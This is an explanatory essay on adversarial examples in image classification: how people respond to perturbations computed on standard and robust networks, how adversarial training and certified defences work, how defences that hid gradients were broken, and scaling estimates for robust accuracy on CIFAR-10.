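Each version has a weakness that another avoids. The result of the first might reflect only sharpening and blurring. In the second, the attacked copies looked more distorted than the mirrored ones, although a separate check suggested that people were not choosing on that basis. The third rules out both explanations, because people gave different answers about the same two copies when the question changed. Its weakness is that people had to answer odd questions, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

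People showed the preference even when the changes were limited to 2 steps out of 255, half the usual ImageNet budget. In the third version, people picked the attacker's choice on 52% of trials at that size, while a network that wasn't used to compute the changes picked it on 85.3%. If the changes determined some answers and the rest were guesses, they determined about 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's.

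Step 2 is therefore false if it means that the attacker's changes influence people no more than other changes of the same size. It should say only that the changes hardly ever alter what people call the picture, which is all the argument needs. When Veerabadran's team showed people single altered images and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps.

The shared bias counts against the idea that networks respond to patterns that have no effect on people. It is also unlikely to come from a close likeness between one network design and the brain, because people were influenced both by changes computed on convolutional networks and by changes computed on self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly. When 396 people had to choose between the two kinds of change, they clearly preferred the self-attention ones as examples of the attacker's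 category. Those changes tended to follow the edges of objects, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the strength of the added edges.

### Changes computed on robust networks

Ilyas and colleagues argue that standard networks rely partly on patterns that people do not use. If so, attacking a standard network is a poor way to find changes that affect what people see, because the attack mostly alters patterns that people ignore. A robust network relies on fewer of those patterns, so an attack on it should produce changes that matter more to people.

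Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this using photographs of nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. They used four ResNet-50 networks, one standard and three made robust by adversarial training with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They ran PGD on each network with many different budgets, both untargeted and targeted at each of the eight wrong categories in turn.

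They then showed the results to 119 people online. Each picture appeared at the centre of gaze for 200 milliseconds, about three times as long as in Elsayed's experiment, with no flashes of noise afterwards. Nine labelled buttons then appeared in random positions, and people had unlimited time to choose the one that best described the picture. Some trials showed only a circle or a triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each person pressed a button at random, and corrected for it.

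For people, as for networks, the direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. Changes computed on the standard network barely affected people's answers, even at an ℓ2 budget of 30, and did not steer them toward a chosen category. At the same budget, changes computed on the robust network trained at a budget of 3 moved about 90% of answers off the original category. When these changes targeted a specific category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Mixing in a real photograph from the target category, within the same budget, did not raise the share of answers for that category above its starting level.

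The effect hardly changed when the pictures were shown for between 100 and 800 milliseconds, which is within the range of a normal glance. It also did not depend on using familiar photographs. The targeted attack succeeded 51% of the time on pictures of the same animals from other sources, and 55% of the time on miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media.

The attack succeeded 70% of the time even when it started from random static. This is close to the experiment needed to compare category sizes fairly, in which researchers alter static until people see an animal in it. But the figure probably overstates how readily people see one, because they had to pick one of the nine animals, and Gaziv's team say that for some categories the altered static often looked unconvincing.

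The amount of adversarial training mattered too. A network trained at a budget of 1 predicted people's answers much less well, and its targeted attacks were less efficient than mixing in a photograph. Training at 10 instead of 3 brought no further gain, and each unit of change to the image affected people somewhat less.

The result for the standard network strongly supports step 2, because people kept their labels even when the changes were about five times as large as the usual ImageNet budget allows. The result for the robust network undermines step 3, that the network's category is less stable than the human one. Step 3 is appealing partly if we believe that people would keep their labels under *any* change that small, but Gaziv's team found some that change them.

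These changes fool robust networks as well as people. Reznik and colleagues add that a partial resemblance between a network and human vision can produce such transfer, so it does not necessarily mean that their category boundaries lie in the same places.

Gaziv and colleagues also measured how much less sensitive people were to these changes than the robust network. For a fairer comparison, they used a second network with the same design and kind of training but different random starting weights, because the changes had been computed on the first. People needed a change about twice as large as this second network did for the same effect.

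That twofold gap probably exaggerates people's advantage. Changes computed on one ResNet-50 work far better on another ResNet-50 than on a human brain, and using a model closer to human vision might produce smaller changes that work on people. For this reason, the team describes its figures for people as lower bounds. Better attacks can only lower the estimate of how large a change people withstand, just as they can only lower a model's robust accuracy.

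### How small a change of 30 is

An ℓ2 length of 30 is small compared with the typical distance between two photographs, but large compared with the changes usually allowed in adversarial examples. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that random noise up to this length leaves people's categories intact, and that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The usual ImageNet budget lets each number in the picture shift by up to 4 of the 255 steps, which gives a maximum length of 6.1. Spread evenly, a length of 30 would shift every number by about 20 steps, which anyone who looks carefully can see.

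The attacker can also concentrate the change in a small part of the image. An ℓ2 budget of 30 is enough to repaint 300 pixels from white to black, since that changes 900 color values by 1 each and the square root of 900 is 30. In a picture 224 pixels wide, 300 pixels make a line 100 pixels long and 3 thick. Such a line can turn a 1 into a 7, and a reader who then says "seven" has not shown that their grasp of numbers is unstable. Staying within a budget this large therefore doesn't guarantee that the picture still shows what it showed before.

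Standard networks fail at much shorter distances. The changes that made AlexNet label assorted photographs "ostrich" had an ℓ2 length of about 2.5 when scaled to this image size, a twelfth of 30. Even if 30 counts as small, the evidence doesn't show that people are as sensitive to small changes as standard networks are. The measured gap between people and robust networks is much smaller, a factor of two.

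### Single neurons in monkeys

Experimenters can also record from a brain and use the recordings to adjust an image. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this with monkeys in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, recording from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Over repeated rounds, they used network models of primate vision to search for image changes with a small ℓ2 norm that would alter the response at one recording site as much as possible.

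According to Gaziv and colleagues, two of whom worked on that study, individual sites were about as sensitive as individual units in the deep layers of robust networks. The robust networks also predicted which very small changes would have an unexpectedly strong effect on a site. Because the search was imperfect, the sites could be more sensitive than it showed.

This makes it hard to explain the stability of human categories by supposing that each neuron ignores small changes. But the monkeys would not necessarily have mistaken one object for another, because a judgement about a category draws on many neurons, and a change designed to disrupt one may have little effect on the rest. People's labels could therefore be more stable than the responses of any single neuron that contributes to them.

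Brain imaging also suggests that the visual system registers adversarial changes before they affect anyone's answer. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an fMRI study by Han and colleagues that found that early visual cortex represents adversarial changes differently from Gaussian noise. People can respond differently to the two only if their brains distinguish them, but the difference could disappear at a later stage of processing without affecting their responses.

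### Noticing a change and changing one's answer

Researchers often call adversarial changes imperceptible, which is a separate claim from saying that people still categorize the image the same way. A person can notice that someone has tampered with a photograph of a dog and still see the same dog.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested the claim for six attacks that have no limit on pixel values. Three change an image's colours, and three redraw parts of it using diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each of 346 people rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

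| Attack | Method | Share of photographs on which it fooled the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| ACA | diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| cAdv | colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

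The researchers had decided to call an attack imperceptible if the two averages differed by no more than 0.2. The smallest difference was 1.1, so none of the six attacks met this standard. The attack that fooled the network most often was also the easiest for people to spot.

The conditions made the changes easier to notice. Participants had just practised telling edited pictures from real ones, and half of the pictures they rated were altered, so they were more alert than someone scrolling past a photograph. Fazlija's team also suggest that fooling a robust network may have required more obvious changes than fooling a standard one. Even so, the ratings are a good reason not to accept claims that changes are imperceptible unless they have been tested on people.

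Nobody asked the participants in those experiments what the pictures showed, so the results give no information about labels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 paper, describes an experiment in which people did name the pictures, though the changes were easy to see. The attack laid a geometric pattern over photographs from ten very different categories, using the settings that had fooled some of the researchers' networks most often. Six people still named more than 93% of the pictures correctly at every level of difficulty. The sample is tiny, but the result is unsurprising, since people can recognise a dog behind a fence.

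Conversely, an inconspicuous change can influence people. Veerabadran's team found no sign that people's preferences were stronger for the more visible changes. The visibility of a change is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will alter anyone's answer.

### Misreading a picture or seeing a different one

A person may give the attacker's answer for one of three reasons. They may have only a slight preference, like the people who chose which of two omelette pictures was more like a cat but would still have called both pictures omelettes. They may have misread the picture, as people sometimes did when they saw a spider for a fifteenth of a second and pressed "snake". Or the change may have turned the picture into a picture of something else, in which case their answer is right.

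Only misreading an image would be a clear human counterpart to what happens to networks, and Elsayed's experiment is the best evidence that people do this. A person with unlimited time would generally still see the original category, so a careful second look can show that the hurried answer was wrong. This also suggests that people can correct their mistake by looking again, which an ordinary classifier can't do because running the same network on the same file gives the same result.

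The changes that Gaziv's team computed on robust networks are harder to classify. People gave much the same answers after viewing the pictures for 100 milliseconds as for 800, so a slightly longer look did not correct them. This suggests that many of the pictures now showed the new animal at least as plainly as the old one. If so, people were reporting what the pictures showed, and a network that kept the label "dog" would be making an invariance error.

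But 800 milliseconds is still short, and people could not use the nine buttons to report "a dog with something like a beak". When the attack aimed at two categories at once, people could often recognise features of both in one image. Some of the 60% who gave the targeted answer may likewise have seen both animals and reported the more striking one. If so, they were not mistaken, and they still saw the original animal.

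Giving people more time to look would not settle every case, because it is unclear what would make their answer wrong. If "what the picture shows" means what most people see when they can look as long as they like, then the majority cannot be wrong under those conditions. If the answer instead depends on the picture's history, an altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog because the camera was pointed at one. But then, if someone painted a perfect bird over the dog, everyone who said "bird" would be mistaken. Elsayed and colleagues wrote in 2018 that any attempt to fool people who have unlimited time would need a better source of truth than people's own labels.

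On either reading, people are not locally stable at a budget of 30, because local stability doesn't depend on whether the label is right. This isn't necessarily a fault in human categories. If the changes altered what the pictures show, the experiment mainly shows that pixel distance is a bad measure of how much a picture's meaning has changed.

The same problem can arise within the usual budgets when the images are small. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks of 8/255 on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred categories. When an attack fooled the network, the altered image fairly often looked like a different category to the researchers too. This was an informal observation, but it fits with the small human check by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which about one in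 ten attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer suited its original label. Both cases involved networks designed to resist attack. When a network relies more on what people can see, an attacker has to change more of what people see to fool it.

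## What adversarial training does and how far it has got

The robust networks in Gaziv's experiments were trained adversarially, on freshly attacked images with their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step version of this method in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues developed the form that most later work builds on. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has raised accuracy under attack from zero to almost three-quarters. Most other defences failed against well-designed attacks.

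### One step of training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over training images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is the training. If this loss came close to zero, no change within the budget could flip a training image's label. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so PGD takes its place. On CIFAR-10, one step of Mądry's training went as follows.

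1. Take a small batch of training photographs with their labels.
2. Move each photograph to a random point within 8/255 of the original, then run seven PGD steps of 2/255 each against the network as it currently stands.
3. Compute the loss on the altered photographs using the original labels, so that an attacked horse still counts as "horse".
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, treating the altered photographs as fixed.
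5. Discard the altered photographs. When the same originals come round again, attack them again, because the network has changed.

The fourth step needs some justification because the altered photographs depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the slope of a maximum equals the slope at the point where the maximum occurs, so one can treat that point as fixed. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss fell steadily in practice.

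Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry's team trained with single-step attacks at a large budget, the network learned to handle the narrow range of images that such attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD. The network has to be large because a robust decision boundary must go round a small box centred on each training photograph, rather than just pass between the photographs. Small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

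All this attacking is expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues count the cost in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of computing the network's output for an image. An ordinary training step costs about three, because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as long as computing the output. Their adversarial step costs 27:

- 20 for ten PGD steps, each with one forward pass and one gradient for the image alone, which is cheaper than a gradient for the weights;
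- 1 to record the output for the unaltered image, which their version of the attack needs;
- 2 to compute the outputs for the unaltered and altered images;
- 4 to work out the weight adjustment from both.

Each step is therefore nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Mądry's network labelled 87.3% of untouched test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this exchange explicit. They divided a classifier's errors under attack into two groups: images it already gets wrong, and images it gets right but which lie close enough to a boundary for an attack to flip them. Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each group:

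L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term is small when the network labels the untouched image correctly, and the second is small when the network's output hardly changes under attack, whatever that output is. β sets the trade-off between accuracy and local stability. The second term doesn't contain the label y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled photographs.

Zhang and colleagues varied β for a modest network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255.

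| β | Accuracy on untouched images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raises accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers ordinary accuracy by about 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raises accuracy under attack by only 6 more points and lowers ordinary accuracy by another 5. With a much larger network and β at 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's network in the same test.

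Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy with a line cut into stripes of width ε, whose correct labels alternate. A perfect classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 100% but a robust accuracy of zero, because every point is within reach of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets half the points right, with or without an attack. This proves that the two goals can conflict, but it's an odd model of photographs, because the perfect classifier fails only when the attacker's budget allows changes large enough to alter the correct answer. For photographs, the fragile but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe are a more plausible source of the conflict. On handwritten digits, an easier task, TRADES raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

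The loss of accuracy on untouched images has shrunk since then. Bartoldson's best network labels 93.68% of untouched CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best ordinary networks are close to 100%. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinarily trained ones, which RobustBench does not do systematically. It finds that the newest robust networks come closer to the accuracy of ordinary networks than early ones did, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

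Much of the improvement came from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now train on millions of synthetic ones made by image generators. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks with different settings and tried to predict each one's robust accuracy from its settings. The most useful predictors were whether the network was trained on synthetic images, which loss it used and how many weights it had. The choice of loss made a large difference without synthetic images, but it mattered less when they were used, and the size of the network mattered more.

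### Defences that hid the gradient

Because adversarial training is slow and lowers accuracy, researchers have tried many defences intended to avoid these problems. Suppose one of them rounds every pixel to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. Most tiny changes now have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction for changing the image. But larger changes within the budget can still push pixels past the rounding thresholds and change the label. An attacker can find these changes by running the image through the rounding as usual, then computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there.

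Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways in which defences hide gradients, and a way round each:

- Some defences include an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding. The attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient.
- Some alter the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages it over many runs.
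- Some pass the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on hiding their gradients, and the paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Four of the seven had claimed robustness on CIFAR-10 to pixel changes of up to about 8/255, and their accuracy fell to between 0% and 9%. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them, Mądry's network, kept 47% accuracy.

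Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an evaluation has gone wrong, such as a one-step attack beating a many-step one, an attacker without access to the network beating one who has it, or random guessing finding adversarial images that a gradient attack missed. An attack allowed to change the image by any amount should succeed every time, because it could replace the whole picture. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failure when limited to small changes is no evidence of robustness.

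A defence that hides gradients may delay a real attacker by making the errors near each photograph harder to find. It doesn't make the category more stable, because the category's boundaries are still as close to the photographs as they were.

### A fixed test and a defence that passed it

Until 2020, researchers mostly chose which attacks to test their own defences against. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to adjust, so that everyone could use the same test. It combines several attacks because one attack may fail badly on some classifiers, but in their tests at least one of the four always worked well. Even when two attacks succeed equally often, they may succeed on different images, so running both catches more errors.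 The maintainers of RobustBench, which relies on AutoAttack, also accept results from better attacks.

A defence can still pass a fixed test without being robust. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes a three-part defence inspired by the eye, which makes constant small movements and sees the same object at many levels of blur.

1. It makes copies of the photograph at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and gives the network all the copies at once.
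2. It takes a classification from several layers of the network as well as the last. An attack that changes the final answer from "dog" to "car" often leaves earlier layers still favouring "dog".
3. It combines the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. After adjusting the scores so that no layer or category dominates, the rule takes something like the third-highest score for each category instead of the average. One fooled layer can't then decide the result.

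Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures rose to 78% and 51%, well above the records at the time. Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target category. They took this as a good sign because they hypothesised that a network is robust if the changes that fool it typically make sense to people.

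Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence's gradients were hidden. The loss around a photograph was full of spikes, mostly because of the random alterations. They also retrained the last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial neighbour, and the attack used in the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time. They then trained the defence from the published code and strengthened the attack in stages.

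| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random alterations | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Very little of the claimed robustness was therefore left on CIFAR-10. The defence did achieve something on CIFAR-100, though far less than 48%. These figures come from 100 test images and typically varied by two or three points between runs.

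The re-evaluation at first used a faulty version of the attack, which ran in several stages and applied the 8/255 limit afresh at each one, so the total change could grow to ten times the limit. Fort discovered the mistake, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. Jie Zhang and colleagues could not test the versions with adversarial training because neither the networks nor their training code was public, so the claims of 78% and 51% have been neither confirmed nor refuted.

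The case also weakens the common argument that a network has learned something like the human category "dog" if an image needs dog-like changes before the network labels it "dog". This network met this condition for many images, yet tiny changes still flipped its label. So the recognisable horses and dogs that Salvatore's team generated using robust networks can't by themselves establish that those networks' boundaries are far from ordinary photographs.

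### A guarantee instead of a test

Robust accuracy is only an upper estimate, whereas randomized smoothing provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack. Engineers train a network on noisy images, then have it label perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each new photograph and use the most common label.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each number in the image, and the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below

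R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed label. R is called the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The formula is the flat-boundary calculation of Ford and colleagues, used as a guarantee. Changing the photograph by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The winning label loses most support if its region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even then, its share only falls to

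Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above half as long as δ is shorter than R.

With σ at 0.25 and p at 99%, the radius is 0.58, slightly more than the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. Engineers have to estimate p from a sample, which limits what they can certify. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, they can be 99.9% confident that p is above 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is much harder to cover because it allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. To certify that radius at the same noise level, the network could mislabel at most about two noisy copies in a trillion, and no realistic sample could confirm that. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the photograph harder to recognise.

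The guarantee covers local stability alone, so it holds just as well when the label is wrong.

### From 44% to 74%

The CIFAR-10 test with AutoAttack at 8/255 shows how adversarial training has improved over time. Mądry's 2017 network scores 44% on this test, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. The record reached 71% in 2023, and Bartoldson's team raised it to 73.71% in 2024. Progress then slowed sharply. In the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, the highest AutoAttack score was MeanSparse's 75.28%.

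Better attacks have lowered the oldest of these figures by only about two points since 2017, when Mądry's team measured 45.8% with their own strongest attack. The accuracy of defences that hid their gradients fell by far more in a single evaluation. This difference is the best reason to think that adversarial training really moves the boundaries away from the photographs.

Adversarial training hasn't made networks stable enough to disprove the first step of the argument from adversarial examples, which is that small computed changes flip networks' labels. AutoAttack still flips the labels of about a fifth of the photographs that Bartoldson's best network otherwise labels correctly, even though the photographs are tiny and fall into only ten categories.

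That network has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, mostly synthetic. The team found that earlier researchers had used networks too large for the number of images they trained on. With the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher.

### The predicted limit near 90%

To find out how much further this approach can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic collections of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

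L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. For ideal synthetic images, which match real ones statistically, the fit gave exponents of 0.24 for N and 0.23 for D. Halving the first term therefore takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The constant E, 0.48 in this fit, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

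A straight-line fit turns loss into accuracy:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

Setting L to 0.48 gives the predicted limit of 90%, but this figure depends on the assumptions. Another formula the team fitted puts E at 0.52, which would lower the limit to 87%. Using images from one of the best generators then available, instead of ideal images, would lower it to about 84%. The accuracies are also for a 40-step PGD attack, and are about a percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. Most importantly, the limit is a long extrapolation, since the best network the team trained reached 74%.

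Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. This is several hundred million times the computation that went into their best network, and would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time about 3,000 years.

Most of that computing power would go toward the last few percentage points of accuracy. At 10²⁵ operations, the fit predicts a loss of 0.53 (about 86% accuracy) with ideal images and 0.61 (about 80%) with images from an existing generator. Better synthetic images could therefore improve accuracy as much as an enormous increase in computing power.

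Debenedetti's team fitted a simpler formula to their own networks and found that robust accuracy grows as computation to the power 0.01. Ten times as much computation would raise 70% to about 71.6%. Extrapolating from Bartoldson's best network with this formula also gives about 80% at 10²⁵ operations. The agreement is encouraging, but Debenedetti's data covered only a hundredfold range of computation. The two formulas also differ with enough computation, because Debenedetti's is a power law, which has no limit and would eventually pass 100%.

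### Three people and 2,629 pictures

The human estimate of 90% comes from a small study. AutoAttack had fooled Bartoldson's best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those the network got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the originals, and said how confident they were. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

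On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked images they were shown right. The team assumed they would also have got the other 7,371 right, which the network had labelled correctly under attack, giving an average of 90.46% for all 10,000. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

The team also counted the images that no longer fitted their label. They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network, often because the image now clearly showed another animal. The rest showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

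Three researchers who knew that the images came from attacks are a poor sample of people in general. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures in unaltered form, so some of their errors were unrelated to the attack. The match between the human estimate and the predicted limit for networks could therefore be a coincidence. E would be above zero if some attacked images were invalid, but a weakness in the network design or training method could also raise it above zero.

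Even so, the study gives a good reason not to aim for 100%. A network could reach 100% only by making invariance errors, such as keeping the label "horse" on pictures that people now see as dogs.

Replacing 100% with 90% would also be a mistake. AutoAttack searched for changes that fooled this particular network, and only incidentally produced pictures that also misled people. An attack aimed at people would probably find more of these pictures, and the team accept that their figures don't measure how people would do under such an attack. A network that matched people perfectly would relabel all of those pictures too, so it might score well below 90%.

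Invalid images can also get into training. Bartoldson's team show a horse that the ten-step training attack has turned into something between a horse and a dog. Training on it with the label "horse" teaches the network to ignore a change that people would notice. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but the example suggests that a larger training budget could make a network's category more stable but less like the human one.

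### Changes that the training did not include

These results are for changes of at most 8/255 to any pixel value. People also recognise a horse when a photograph is tilted or has an odd tint, but adversarial training gives little reason to expect that a network will. Rotating a small photograph by five degrees moves details near its edges by more than a pixel. Where a white horse meets a dark field, some pixel values then change by most of their range. These changes are far larger than the ones the network trained on.

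Robustness under one measure of distance carries over to others to some extent. Mądry's network for handwritten digits was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, which changed each pixel by up to 0.3, but it kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 changes of length 4.5, which are large enough to confuse people. Its accuracy fell sharply when the attacker could change each pixel by slightly more than 0.3. Athalye's team, citing earlier work, noted in 2018 that training on ℓ∞ attacks alone gives only limited robustness under other measures.

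*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* provides more recent evidence, from changes with no size limit. Researchers laid geometric masks over half of the training photographs and retrained three ordinary ImageNet networks on them. The networks' resistance carried over to masks with a different structure but not to masks in new colours, so they had learned to ignore something narrower than "a pattern in front of the object". The experiment tests the same principle as PGD training, which is to alter the training images and keep their labels, but it isn't a direct test of PGD training because the masks weren't computed from gradients.

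Colour also mattered in the 2025 study by Fazlija and colleagues, which tested an adversarially trained network on attacks it had not been trained on. One colour attack fooled the network on 92% of photographs. Most of these were probably sensitivity errors, because changing an object's colour rarely turns it into a different object.

Engineers could add rotations, colour shifts and masks to the training attacks, but they couldn't be sure that the list was complete. They would also need a limit for each kind of change, because a change that is harmless in one picture can alter what another shows. A slight colour shift may turn a lime into a lemon, for example, while a horse would still look like a horse. To set these limits correctly, engineers would need to know in advance where people draw the boundaries between categories, which is what the network was supposed to learn.

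## Whether robust networks draw category boundaries where people do

Adversarial training makes a network's labels more stable near its training photographs but doesn't directly constrain them elsewhere. The usual ImageNet setting limits changes to an ℓ2 length of 6.1, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. On a straight line from a photograph of a lion to one of a race car, the training therefore covers at most the first and last 5%. The label has to change somewhere in the other 90%, and two networks with the same robust accuracy can change it at quite different points. High robust accuracy is therefore no direct evidence that a network's boundary between lions and race cars is near the one people draw.

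### One budget for every picture

The training attack uses the same budget for every picture, but people's boundaries are closer to some pictures than to others. Suppose people would relabel a faintly drawn 7 after a change of length 0.5, and a bold one only after a change of length 5. With a budget of 1.5, the network learns to keep calling the faint digit a 7 even after people would call it a 1. For the bold digit, the same training covers less than a third of the distance to people's boundary. No single budget suits both pictures, because reducing it to fit the faint digit would cover even less of that distance for the bold one.

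A network can learn to ignore changes that matter to people by relying on a feature that is too robust. If every 7 in a training set leaned to the right and every 1 stood upright, a network could label them all correctly by their slant, and erasing the top bar of a 7 would not affect its answer. The slant is the opposite of a non-robust feature because it survives changes that should alter the label.

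The two kinds of error are related exactly in the task with two concentric spheres. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an imperfect network is open to one kind of attack or the other, depending on which sphere the attacker starts from. For example, if the simple network with an ellipsoid boundary has one α of 0.5, when it should be between 0.59 and 1, the boundary crosses that axis at a distance of 1/√0.5, or 1.41, outside both spheres.

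- If the attacker slides a point along the outer sphere to that axis, the correct label stays "outer" but the network switches to "inner". This is a sensitivity error.
- If the attacker takes a point on the inner sphere and pushes it straight out along the axis, from 1 to 1.3, the correct label becomes "outer" but the network keeps "inner". This is an invariance error.

The sensitivity attack and the invariance attack end at the same mislabelled point. The type of error depends only on where the attacker began, and robust accuracy measures only sensitivity errors.

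The same paper measured how often people change their answer when an image is altered within a set limit. Its attack tries to change what the picture shows, without using the network. In a human study, it succeeded on 55% of images when the limit was on the number of pixels changed (the ℓ0 norm) and on 21% under an ℓ∞ limit. A network that agreed with people about every one of those pictures could therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 79% under that ℓ∞ limit, and any network that scored higher would be giving the original label to some pictures that people now label differently.

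### Large changes that leave the label in place

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual attack. He looked for an image x′ far from the original x that still gets the correct label y:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε, subject to f(x′) = y.

Borji's search works like PGD, except that each step lowers the loss of the correct label instead of raising it, and the projection keeps the image at least ε away from the original. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Borji could move images a Euclidean distance of about 16, more than a quarter of the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one, while the network still gave the correct label with almost complete confidence.

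He then showed the results to five people, who chose among the ten categories and "cannot tell". As a control, he also showed them images with random noise of the same length.

| Minimum length of the change (ℓ2) | Network correct | People correct, computed change | People correct, random noise | People answering "cannot tell", computed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% | 7% |
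| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% | 83% |

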